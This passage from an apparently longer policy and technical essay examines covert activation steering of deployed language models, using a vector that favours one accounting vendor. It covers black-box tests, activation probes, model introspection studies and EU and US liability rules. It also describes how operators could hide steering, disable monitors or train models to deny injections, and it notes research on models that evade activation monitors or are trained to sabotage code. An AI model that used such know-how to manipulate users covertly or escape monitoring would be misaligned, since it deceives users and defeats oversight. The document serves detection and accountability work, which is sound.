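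Camargo extends the point informally to hidden prompts, retrieval, activation steering and sampling settings, which can also produce overlapping patterns of answers. The proof limits only what a tester can conclude about the cause from answers alone. Other evidence can narrow the possible causes considerably.

Published weights help an outside tester most, because the tester can run them and compare the results with a host's. If Meta's weights recommend the vendor 50% of the time and a host's copy recommends it 62% of the time, with the same visible prompt and settings, Meta's training does not explain the difference. Something between the published model and the answer has changed. The host may have added a vector, a prompt or an adapter, or replaced the weights, but the tester cannot tell which. If the requests went through a gateway, sending them directly to the host would show whether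 the gateway was responsible.

Comparing accounts can help even without published weights. If two customers repeatedly send identical requests with the same settings and get particular recommendations at clearly different rates, the provider must be processing their requests differently. It may be adding hidden text for one customer, routing the two to different models, or steering the model for one of them.

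The proof is hardest to get around when a developer keeps its weights secret and steers every customer the same way. Comparing the model's outputs with an earlier sample can reveal a change, but the developer can reply that it released a better model. If the model has favoured a product from the start, the developer can plausibly say that the model simply prefers it.

An investigator needs the provider's logs to challenge that explanation. A complete record would include the finished prompt, the retrieved text, the active adapters and vectors, and the sampling settings. With this record and access to the model, the investigator could rerun the questions, switching off one component at a time. If the share fell from 62% to 50% with the vector off, and stayed at 62% with anything else off, the vector would fairly clearly be the cause. But management could omit the vector from the logs, so the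 investigator would also want to confirm that the logged settings reproduce the answers customers received.

### Who could run a standing programme

Researchers already run parts of such a programme. Leshin and colleagues publish their results on a website, Stability Arena, and Gao and colleagues have released their software and a million model answers. To test hosts of open-weight models, researchers need only ordinary accounts, the published weights and enough computing power to run them. Keeping the tests running is harder. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project that monitored five services with standard benchmarks but stopped after 40 days because of the cost. The newer tests use much shorter answers, so a university group or charity could afford to run them for years.

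Consumer organisations are better placed to test the apps people use. An app may add its own prompts and filters, so a clean result from the underlying API is weak evidence that the app is clean. The testers would need accounts with different histories, languages and locations, because an operator might steer only some users. Camargo suggests asking the assistant to compare brand A with brand B and then B with A, which separates a preference for a brand from a tendency to favour whichever name comes first. Such a test can uncover a consistent preference without a reference model, though it can't show whether anyone paid for it.

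A regulator could obtain the missing reference answers by testing a model before release. Ristea and Mavroudis describe an auditor who does this and later wants to know whether the public version is the same. The auditor could store several thousand answers from that test and compare new ones with them every week. A regulator with legal powers to demand logs could also investigate why a model failed a test. However, existing rules may not give the regulator a clear reason to begin. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers, from the customer's side, whether a provider delivers the service it promised.

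Large customers can test a model with their own past requests, which resemble their real use better than any public test. A bank could save 1,000 typical questions, record the answers when it approves a model, and repeat the questions every night. Its contract could also require the provider to keep a reference version available and explain any significant difference.

None of these groups should publish an accusation based on one failed test. They could first repeat the test with new wording and control subjects, then ask the provider for an explanation, such as the one Parasail gave for its change of hardware. Bruckner releases the raw answers with their times and hosts so that the companies can check or contest the findings. A provider that disputes a result could then rerun the same questions and look for the cause in its own logs.

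## Detecting steering inside the model's computation

Outside testers need more than a hundred answers to notice a modest bias, but a steering vector changes the model's activations from the first token it affects. People who favour internal detection want a monitor to look for these changes or the model itself to report them. In principle, either could flag a single answer before anyone relied on it.

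Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers injected vectors, usually for simple concepts such as "bread" or "London". A vector that makes a model slightly favour one accounting package would probably be harder to detect.

### Why steered activations match no prompt

In April 2026 this position gained some theoretical support. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved that almost surely no text prompt can put a model into the same internal state as a steering vector does.

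A context window has room for only a finite number of different prompts, whereas activations can take a continuous range of values. Prompts therefore reach only scattered points in the space of possible activations. Steering moves the model away from one of these points, and the proof shows that it almost never lands on another. For any two prompts, let

g(Θ) = ‖r̃(Θ) − r′(Θ)‖²

where Θ is the model's weights, r̃ the steered activations for the first prompt and r′ the ordinary activations for the second. If the two match, g is zero. Because the model consists of smooth operations, g is a real-analytic function, meaning that a Taylor series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g is not zero, which leaves only the second possibility. If a developer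 draws the starting weights at random, the probability of a match is therefore zero, and an earlier result shows that ordinary training preserves this property.

The theorem covers random vectors and vectors computed as the difference between two averages. Someone could design a vector that makes the steered activations match another prompt's activations at one token, but the two sets of activations would almost surely differ at the next.

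The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas real servers round their numbers. Rounding slightly changes an honest server's activations, so a detector that required an exact match would flag honest answers too. The proof also sets no minimum distance between steered and ordinary activations. Even if steered activations almost surely never match a real prompt's exactly, they could still be extremely similar. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close they can come.

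The experiments used three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. An algorithm that tried every token in the vocabulary recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The nearest match to the steered activations was usually the original prompt, so the vector had moved the model only a short way from its normal state. The theorem is a good reason to look for a detector but does not provide one.

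### Monitors that read activations

A practical monitor has to decide how unusual an activation must be to raise an alarm. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, estimate how detectable a vector v is at strength α, assuming that ordinary activations follow a bell curve:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Here Σ describes how much activations normally vary in each direction. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is roughly the size of the push divided by the normal variation in that direction. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 readings, the monitor detects about 97% of pushes with an SNR of 5, 46% with an SNR of 3 and 2% with an SNR of 1. These figures also assume that the monitor has the steering vector and the expected activations for the prompt.

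A monitor can instead learn from examples. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered models' activations in known ways and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier based on a weighted sum, to distinguish altered runs from untouched ones. In two models with about 7 billion parameters each, the probe was right 95.8% and 75.0% of the time on new examples. When it read the last layer before the answer, it made no errors. However, Ferrara trained the probe on labelled examples of the same kind of intervention, which a defender facing an unknown vector would not have.

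Even a good probe is hard to use when steering is rare. If a probe is right 95.8% of the time on both steered and ordinary requests, and a steering vector affects 0.03% of traffic, then in a million requests the probe would catch 287 of the 300 steered ones and raise about 42,000 false alarms. Grouping the alarms by subject would help much more than reading them one by one. If nearly every question about accounting software raised an alarm and only about 4% of other questions did, the security team would quickly know which subject to investigate.

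A company with full access could avoid much of this guesswork by comparing the output of layer 15 with the input to layer 16. The two are normally identical, but in the running example they differ by the steering vector. This check would need the activations before and after every inference hook, so it would depend on whoever controls the serving code.

### Asking the model

Users cannot normally read a model's activations, but they can question the model. Lindsey (2026) tested this approach at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by injecting concepts into models' activations and examining what the models reported. The Decoder reported in *According to Anthropic, language models can perceive some of their own internal* that Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time.

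Later studies of open-weight models disagree about how widespread this ability is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces it to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Removing a model's tendency to refuse requests raised detection sharply, though few providers would give up refusals for better detection. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked three models which of ten tokens, if any, someone had altered. All three did much better than guessing, but the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well in earlier trials. Ferrara found no such ability in eight models, but altered activations in other ways, such as scaling them, which may explain some of the disagreement.

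Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models of 7 to 70 billion parameters to detect injected concepts, training them on 500 concepts and testing them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%.

| Study | Models | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1, without special training | About 20% | None in 100 trials on production models |
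| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B, before and after removing refusals | 10.8%, then 63.8% | 0%, then 7.3% |
| Zou and colleagues | Three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters | 44% to 66% correctly located, against 10% by guessing | 11% to 37% |
| Ferrara | Eight models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters | No better than chance | As common as correct reports |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Seven models trained to detect injections | 43.3% to 95.5% | None on clean controls |

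The studies used different strengths and questions, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The last row also overstates how well detection would work in practice. Each evaluation had up to 125 clean trials, and zero false alarms in 125 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa varied the injection's position in the text, one of their models raised false alarms in 4% to 6% of clean trials.

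Detection also depended heavily on the vector. A trained Gemma model detected none of the injections at a strength of 0.5 and 94% at a strength of 2. When the researchers computed vectors by other methods, its detection rate ranged from 1% to 96%, depending on how closely the direction matched those in its training. Detection also varied with the depth of the injection. For Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the detection rate was 88% when they trained and tested it two-thirds of the way through the model, but 35% halfway through, close to layer 15 in the running example.

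Someone must also ask the model about an injection while the vector is active. If a user opens a new conversation and asks whether anyone has injected a thought, the classifier will not flag the question, the serving code will add no vector, and the correct answer will be no. The user might also have to explain what an injection is. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, models detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms when the prompt did not mention that one was possible.

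Naming an injected concept is weak evidence of detection, because a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to mention bread anyway. *Did I See It or Think It?* (November 2026), a study of models that process images and text, found that a model can detect an injection without naming the concept. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 61% of concept injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than when the researchers steered it without asking about injected thoughts.

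Anthropic's July 2026 follow-up, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, may explain part of this unevenness. It describes the J-space, a small set of activation patterns that each make the model more likely to say a particular word later. When the researchers injected one of these patterns into Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model reported the concept in most trials. They then split ordinary concept vectors into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance but produced nearly all the reports. Injecting the rest produced few reports, even at several times the strength.

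A vector that acts mainly outside the J-space might therefore steer an answer without the model being able to report it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarises another experiment, in which researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while Claude was processing a Spanish passage. Claude named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Much of the computation that shapes an answer evidently happens outside the part Claude can report.

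An engineer can also read the J-space without asking the model anything. Anthropic did this with a model it had trained to sabotage code, and found words such as "secretly" and "fraud" there before the model had written any code. Anthropic also used the method in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. But the method would be less revealing in the running example, because a model comparing accounting packages should have vendors' names in its J-space even if nobody has steered it.

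### Detection without resistance

Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that training models to detect steering made them more susceptible to it. They gave five models 150 factual questions and steered each towards a particular wrong answer. After detection training, every model gave that answer more often than before, by 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly.

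The training also damaged other abilities. The Gemma model's score fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a general-knowledge test and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics. Scaling the adapter down to 70% of its strength recovered most of the loss but cut detection from 95% to 77%. Qwen models lost less on these tests, but Qwen 2.5 32B became less safe. Without steering, it complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. The process took only about 30 GPU-hours per model, so the damage to the model is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of computing.

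Some models can recover from steering without being trained to do so. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them towards unrelated ones. Llama-3.3-70B interrupted itself and gave a better answer in 3.8% of cases, while the other four did so in under 1%. In one case, steering towards body positions disrupted an explanation of probability until the model wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to get back on track whenever it went off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

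The model seems to detect its mistake mainly from the text it has already written. In tests by McKenzie and colleagues, an unsteered copy given the same kind of off-topic opening corrected itself more often than the steered model. Such detection helps little in the running example, where the steered answer stays on topic and recommends a reasonable product. Resistance to steering could also interfere with a vector that a provider adds for safety, because the model cannot distinguish hostile from helpful steering.

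### Tracing an effect to a vector

Suppose an investigator finds the vector, switches it off and sees the vendor's share fall from 62% to 50%. The operator could reply that the vector was meant for something else, and that any disturbance of that size would have tipped a close choice. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, published a method in August for testing that kind of explanation. It compares the suspect vector with control vectors, after adjusting their strengths so that all of them disturb the model equally on unrelated prompts:

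κ = E[KL(p ‖ p_v)]

Here p is the model's normal probability distribution over the next token, p_v is the distribution when a vector is added, and KL is a standard measure of the difference between them.

They tried it on a vector meant to stop a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from agreeing with users' mistakes. The vector's average effect was larger than that of each of 320 random directions, and of each of another 320 drawn from the directions in which activations vary most. They made a third group of 320 by rebuilding the vector from its contrasting pairs of examples after randomly swapping the labels within each pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the original, which was enough for the vector to fail the strict test.

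But those four pointed in nearly the same direction as the original, so they were poor controls. The random directions were weak controls for the opposite reason, since almost all were nearly at right angles to the original and therefore easy to outperform. An investigator should therefore report how closely each control resembles the suspect vector, as Luo and colleagues recommend. Their method needs the vector and the model, and preferably the examples used to derive the vector, so it can help explain a vector someone has already found but cannot find a hidden one.

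### Logits, prompts and adapters

Activation monitors miss a logit shift because it happens after the last layer. The activations that precede the altered token are normal, and once the favoured product's name enters the text, the model processes it like any other word. To detect the shift, a monitor would have to compare the logits before and after it, or check the token choice as Karvonen and colleagues do.

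Hidden prompts and slanted search results also produce ordinary activations, because the model is only processing text. The activations can still reveal that text. An auditor with the weights and a full record of activations could in principle recover a hidden prompt with the algorithm that Mishra and colleagues tested, but someone with that much access could normally read the prompt directly.

An adapter changes the calculations inside the layers, and the theorem does not cover it. A probe trained on the original model might detect the difference, but listing the files on the server would be simpler.

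### Who places the monitor and who reads the alarm

Only the host can install the monitor, because neither users nor gateways can read activations on the host's machines. IBM's plug-in for vLLM already lets hosts read them. A linear probe adds a few thousand multiplications per token to a computation that needs billions, so running it costs little. The staff time needed to investigate its alarms could cost far more.

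The company and its users both want to catch a rogue employee or an intruder who steers the model. The security team can receive the monitor's alarms directly, so that nobody on the serving team can add a steering vector and then dismiss the warning. An attacker would then have to keep the vector too weak for the monitor to detect, or disable the monitor. The startup checks and change log should reveal a disabled monitor. Researchers have shown that models can learn to evade activation monitors, so a company should not rely on a probe alone.

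The same monitor is much weaker against the developer's management when the developer also runs the service. Management can leave the monitor out, ignore its alarms or remove it from the servers that handle flagged requests. A working monitor also needs a list of approved vectors, because legitimate steering would otherwise set it off constantly. Management controls that list and can add the vector that favours the accounting vendor, which would look less suspicious than disabling the monitor. Self-report has the same weakness, because a developer that can train a model to report injections can also train it to deny them.

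If a separate company hosts the model, the developer could publish weights trained to report steering, and users could ask the model whether it is being steered when a conversation seems suspicious. The host could still filter the model's reply or load an adapter that stops it from reporting steering.

An outside auditor could receive the alarms and the list of approved vectors, along with hardware attestation that the monitor was running. Management would then have to either disclose a steering vector on that list or explain the alarms it triggered.

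## Who should be legally responsible

Most of the defences against a company's own management need it to cooperate by attaching the notices, running the monitor, admitting the auditor or producing the proofs. Legislators can make cooperation compulsory, but they first have to decide who owes the duty. The developer, the host, the gateway operator and the business that sells the assistant may be four different companies, and perhaps none of them knows everything that happened to an answer.

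Legislators also have to decide whether to require a company to disclose that it steers its model, to provide evidence that an outsider can check, or both. Most current laws rely on disclosure, which works poorly against a company that is willing to lie.

### Six candidates for the duty

Suppose a business sells the accounting assistant under its own brand. It sends questions through a gateway to a host, which runs a model whose weights the developer has published. The host's serving code adds the vector at layer 15. A small firm follows the assistant's advice and pays €200 a year more for its software than it needed to.

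The host has the most direct control, because nobody else in this chain can add or remove the vector. Economists who study liability often want it to fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. But a host with thousands of customers may also load adapters and vectors that those customers supply, and it cannot easily judge whether each one is fair. It can at least record what it loaded, when and for whom.

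The small firm has probably never heard of the host, but it knows the business whose name is on the assistant. That business knows who pays it commission, even if it knows nothing about activations. Making the business liable means users don't have to investigate the companies and technology behind the assistant. However, a two-person start-up may be unable to pay a large award, and the business may also be a victim if the host secretly sold the preference to the vendor.

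Large developers can pay and know their models best, and a regulator can supervise a handful of them more easily than thousands of apps. The case for making them responsible is strongest when the developer runs the service and so controls the inference hooks. It is weak in this example, because the developer cannot see or stop what the host does with a published file. Liability for other companies' changes would also give developers a reason to stop publishing weights, and outside testers would then lose their best reference.

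The gateway may be the only party that knows which host answered a request. It could reasonably have a legal duty to record the route and pass on any notice from the host, but it cannot detect a steering vector on the host's machine.

Chip makers and auditors are attractive candidates for liability because neither normally profits from what the model recommends. A chip maker can be held responsible for the accuracy of its attestation and for revoking insecure versions promptly, but it cannot tell from a hash whether a steering vector is fair. An auditor can make that judgement, although the company under audit usually pays the fee. Liability for careless certificates would encourage auditors to look closely, but if it extended to every steered answer, probably nobody would be willing to do the job.

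### Splitting the duty between companies

These arguments depend on somebody in the chain knowing about both the vector and the money. Suppose the business buys a "sales tuning" option from the host that automatically derives a vector from past conversations that ended in profitable sales. A law against knowingly hiding paid steering might not apply to either company, because only the host knows about the vector and only the business knows about the commission.

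A better rule would make one company legally responsible to the user, even if a supplier changed the model, and require every supplier to tell its customers about changes that apply only to certain requests. The business that sells the assistant is the natural choice to be responsible to the user because the user can identify it. If the host concealed the steering vector, the business could recover its losses from the host. A developer that only published the weights would not be responsible for the host's change.

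The EU's AI Act has a similar arrangement, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A company that substantially modifies such a system can become its legal provider in place of the original one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original provider to supply documentation, describe known limitations and give the new provider technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models and tools also have to agree in writing what information and access they will provide. Advice on accounting software is not a high-risk use, so these rules would not help the small firm.

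### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. They did not suspend the existing prohibitions or the duties on general-purpose models, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms. The Act also applies to non-EU companies that sell in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

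Legal responsibility depends largely on who counts as a provider. McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and makes it available under its own name or brand. In the example, the business is the provider of the assistant and the developer is the provider of the underlying model. The Act has no separate category for a host or a gateway.

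Article 5 bans a few practices outright, including "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that materially distort people's behaviour, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. This ban applies only if significant harm is reasonably likely, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The accounting vector is deliberate and hidden, and it changes about 12 recommendations in 100, but €200 a year is hardly a significant harm to one firm.

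Camargo points out that an effect too small to matter to one person can become large across millions of conversations. If 122,000 extra recommendations each cost a firm €200, the total loss is €24.4 million a year. The ban mentions groups as well as individuals, so a regulator could try to base a case on the total loss. Camargo does not claim that hidden steering automatically breaches Article 5, and the argument seems uncertain for accounting software. It would be much stronger for a vector that affected medical advice. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* takes the ban's aim to be protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions. A hidden vector undermines that ability even when the loss is small, but the ban requires significant harm, so much of this problem falls outside it.

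The transparency rules in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated text in a form that machines can detect, according to the text in EdLaw's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The assistant could meet both requirements and still secretly favour one vendor. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine for a breach at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

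*Article 53* (European Commission), as amended, is more promising. It requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. They must also help businesses that build on the model to understand its capabilities and limitations. *Annex XII* lists the minimum information they must give these businesses, including how the model interacts with outside hardware and software. If the developer ran the service and added the vector itself, a business buying access could argue that an undisclosed bias towards one vendor was a limitation. It could then complain through the Commission's channel for such businesses. RiskTemplate (2026) reports that fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million became available on 2 August.

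The developer's duty does not include telling users, and it would not cover a vector that an independent host added. Developers of open-weight models are also exempt from both documentation duties unless the model poses a systemic risk, which broadly means it is among the most capable.

A host that modifies a model could become the provider of the modified version, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that the modification must normally use at least a third of the computing used to train the original. Deriving a steering vector from 10,000 pairs of about 100 tokens each takes roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations on an 8-billion-parameter model, while training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10^23. The vector can change what the assistant recommends, but deriving it takes only about one 15-millionth of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

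For models with systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* adds duties to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. A provider whose poor security let an intruder install the vector might breach the last duty. That duty would not cover a vector ordered by management, and a slight preference for one accounting package would hardly count as a serious incident.

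Developers can use the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but focuses on large-scale or high-stakes manipulation. The Omnibus says such codes have "limited legal effect" and confirms that they create no presumption of compliance. A company that hid a vector could not use its signature as a defence, though it would face no separate fine for breaking the code.

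### Recommender rules for online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. A commission from a vendor would be an obvious factor to list. But a stand-alone accounting assistant is probably not an online platform, because it does not publish its users' content to the public. Camargo therefore treats these rules as a model for a future law on assistants, which would cover both the ranking of search results and hidden policies that favour particular companies or arguments.

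A chatbot built into a large platform is easier to bring under the Act. In December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it was unclear which version of the model had produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. Even when jurisdiction is clear, a regulator may struggle to link an offence to a particular configuration.

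### US consumer protection law

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against the accounting assistant without a special law on AI, because it already enforces a general ban on deceptive practices. The ban covers omissions that would mislead a reasonable customer about something important. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, anyone who recommends a product should also clearly disclose any financial connection to the seller that the audience would not expect.

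Camargo observes that such rules developed around advertisements people could see, whereas a steered preference looks like the assistant's own judgement. He proposes that users should be able to tell sponsored influence from an assistant's ordinary recommendations whenever payment materially affects them. The existing principles seem to cover a commission-backed vector better than any of the AI-specific rules do. They can also reach the vendor that pays for the preference, which is a useful addition to the six candidates because the vendor always knows about the payment, even when the rest of the knowledge is split among the companies running the stack.

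The FTC has a weaker case if nobody pays for the steering. If a chief executive orders a steering vector that favours a political view, the endorsement guides do not apply, and the FTC would need to find some other misleading claim or omission, such as an advertisement describing the assistant as neutral. The guides also carry no fines of their own, and the FTC often has to obtain an order against a company before it can seek penalties of more than $50,000 for each later violation.

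### "Substantially modified" models under SB 53

California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), they must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If adding a vector or editing a prompt counted as a substantial modification, the law would require a new report.

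The statute does not define the phrase. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A company could decide that only retraining counts. It would have to follow its own rule, but no vector or prompt edit would require a new report.

Elsewhere, the statute's rule for counting training compute refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This suggests that the legislature was mainly thinking of changes to the model itself. An edited prompt is therefore very unlikely to qualify, and the accounting vector probably would not either. An adapter is a closer case because engineers make it by fine-tuning. The best argument for including vectors is that one could switch off a model's refusals to help with biological weapons. That could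 greatly increase a catastrophic risk that SB 53 addresses, even though the weights would be unchanged.

Even if the accounting vector did count, the new report would not have to mention it. The report gives the developer's website and contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. Large developers also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A restriction such as Fable's hidden safeguard might belong in the report, but a preference for one vendor would not.

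SB 53 requires large developers to publish a justification for material changes to their safety frameworks, but this duty does not cover changes to their models. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the statute more broadly, as requiring companies to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system.

Its other provisions are also a poor fit. The ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so it doesn't cover a false claim that the assistant is impartial. Unauthorised changes count as critical safety incidents only if someone alters the weights and this causes death or injury. Developers would therefore not have to report an intruder's steering vector, or an edit like the one that made Grok talk about "white genocide". According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill's late amendments, legislators had narrowed some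 categories of incident to those that actually cause harm.

Under SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation. Hosts, gateways and businesses that did not train the model have no obligations under the law. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, such as one with the Pentagon.

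### New York's law and federal procurement

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* described it as a possible second major state law on frontier AI when it was still a bill. Like SB 53, the Act focuses on large developers and catastrophic harm, so it almost certainly does not cover the accounting vector. Developers will have 72 hours to report safety incidents, whereas California normally allows 15 days, and repeat violations can carry penalties of up to $3 million.

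The federal government has separate rules for the models it buys. In Memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality into their contracts for language models. A hidden political vector would conflict with ideological neutrality. The accounting vector is not ideological, but an agency could argue that a paid preference breaches the truth-seeking principle, which calls for accuracy and objectivity.

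Here the seller owes disclosure to the agency, and members of the public who use the agency's chatbot may learn nothing. The executive order behind the memorandum lets sellers disclose ideological judgements through documents such as the system prompt, specifications and evaluations, none of which has to mention a steering vector. If the seller breaches the contract and does not fix the breach, the agency can terminate the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

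The table applies all these rules to the accounting vector. The higher of the two limits on EU fines normally applies to large companies.

| Rule | Does it cover the vector? | Who must disclose what, and to whom? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if significant harm is likely | Nobody, because the Act bans the practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50 | No | The provider tells users that they are dealing with AI | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
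| AI Act, Article 53 | Arguably, if the developer adds it | The developer gives documentation to the AI Office on request and to businesses that build on the model | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Possibly, if poor security let an intruder add it | The developer reports serious incidents to the AI Office | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Code of Practice | Unlikely | Signatories give documentation and risk reports to the AI Office | None of its own |
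| Digital Services Act | Only within a covered platform | The platform describes its main ranking factors to users | 6% of turnover |
| FTC deception and endorsement rules | Yes, if the vendor pays | The business and the vendor tell users about the payment | Often an order first, then over $50,000 per violation |
| SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Frontier developers publish reports on their models | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
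| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost certainly not | Large developers publish safety information and report incidents to the state | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| M-26-04 | Perhaps, in a federal contract | The seller gives the agency information about the model | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

### Why verification matters more than larger fines

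A fine deters a company only if the company expects to lose more than it gains. If G is the gain from steering and p the chance that someone proves it, the fine F has to satisfy

F > G / p

Suppose the vector produces 122,000 extra recommendations, a tenth of them lead to sales, and each sale earns $40 in commission. The gain is $488,000. With a 10% chance of exposure, the fine would have to exceed about $4.9 million to outweigh that gain. If auditors could raise that chance to 60%, a fine of just over $813,000 would be enough.

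A duty to disclose alone does little to raise p, because a company that hides a vector can also leave it out of its report. SB 53 relies mostly on such reports. Large developers must describe how they use outside evaluators and how involved those evaluators were, but the statute does not require them to let an auditor examine the serving stack.

The Digital Omnibus does much more to enable verification. The AI Office can now order companies to give it access to their AI systems, explain how they work, and keep relevant data and documents. Its officials can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff, and it can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. If a company refuses to cooperate with a formal investigation, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. These powers would let an investigator look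 for a vector in the serving code and ask an engineer why it was there.

However, the AI Office has these powers mainly over AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that are part of a very large platform or search engine. If a separate business sells the accounting assistant, a national authority normally has to investigate. A company could therefore change its regulator by moving the final product to an unrelated firm. The AI Office can use the information it collects only to enforce the Act, which contains no general rule against secretly favouring a vendor, so it has more power to find the vector than to punish anyone for it.

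### Deployment manifests as a legal duty

Ristea and Mavroudis write that because a provider can change a certified system without declaring the change, a regulator has to either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or treat every later interaction as potentially uncertified. Both options are expensive, and neither restores confidence in the original certificate.

Camargo proposes auditing the deployed system as well as the model, using a deployment manifest that contains a hash of each component. A law could require the host to file an updated manifest in an independent transparency log whenever a component changed. An authorised auditor would have the right to see the file behind any hash and to test the whole system. The regulator would then need to repeat an audit only when a relevant component changed.

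In the running example, the host would have to either list the vector and its trigger in the manifest, where an auditor could find them, or file a false manifest. Proving that a manifest is false is easier than proving that a recommendation was unfair. The auditor would still need evidence such as hardware attestation, because the host could send flagged requests to a second group of servers.

The duty would also need safeguards against governments. Camargo describes a hypothetical state that orders assistants to favour official views on selected subjects. The company's steering would then be lawful, and an auditor who reported only to that state would not help users. If the log were published and witnesses in other countries kept copies, the state would at least find it harder to hide when a policy changed.

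### Trade secrets, security and the pace of updates

Companies have good reason to keep some prompts, vectors and trigger rules secret, because competitors could copy them. A manifest need not reveal their contents, since it publishes only hashes. Existing law allows limited secrecy. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from published documents if they keep the full version for five years and describe what they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the secrets. The AI Act protects trade secrets in the documents developers give the AI Office. The harder problem is choosing auditors who do not also work for a competitor.

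Security is a more serious objection. Even a hash can help someone trying to evade a safeguard, because a change shortly after an attack suggests that the company noticed. The law could let a company delay publishing the entry for an urgent security fix, provided that an auditor received the entry immediately. Where possible, auditors should inspect sensitive files at the company, because a central archive of every provider's hidden prompts and safeguards would be an obvious target for intruders.

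Frequent updates would overwhelm an auditor who had to study every change. As with approvals inside the developer, the law could limit prompt review to changes that apply to certain requests or favour a third party. If 2% of 200 weekly changes met that test, the auditor would examine four a week.

Legislators might prefer to set a threshold based on how much a change alters the model's answers. This would avoid SB 53's difficulty with changes that don't alter the weights, but a threshold for average behaviour would miss the running example. If one request in 10,000 concerns accounting software, a 12-point shift in those answers changes the overall average by only 0.0012 percentage points. The threshold would have to apply to each subject separately, and the provider would have to tell the auditor which subjects its triggers select.

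### Who has to prove what happened

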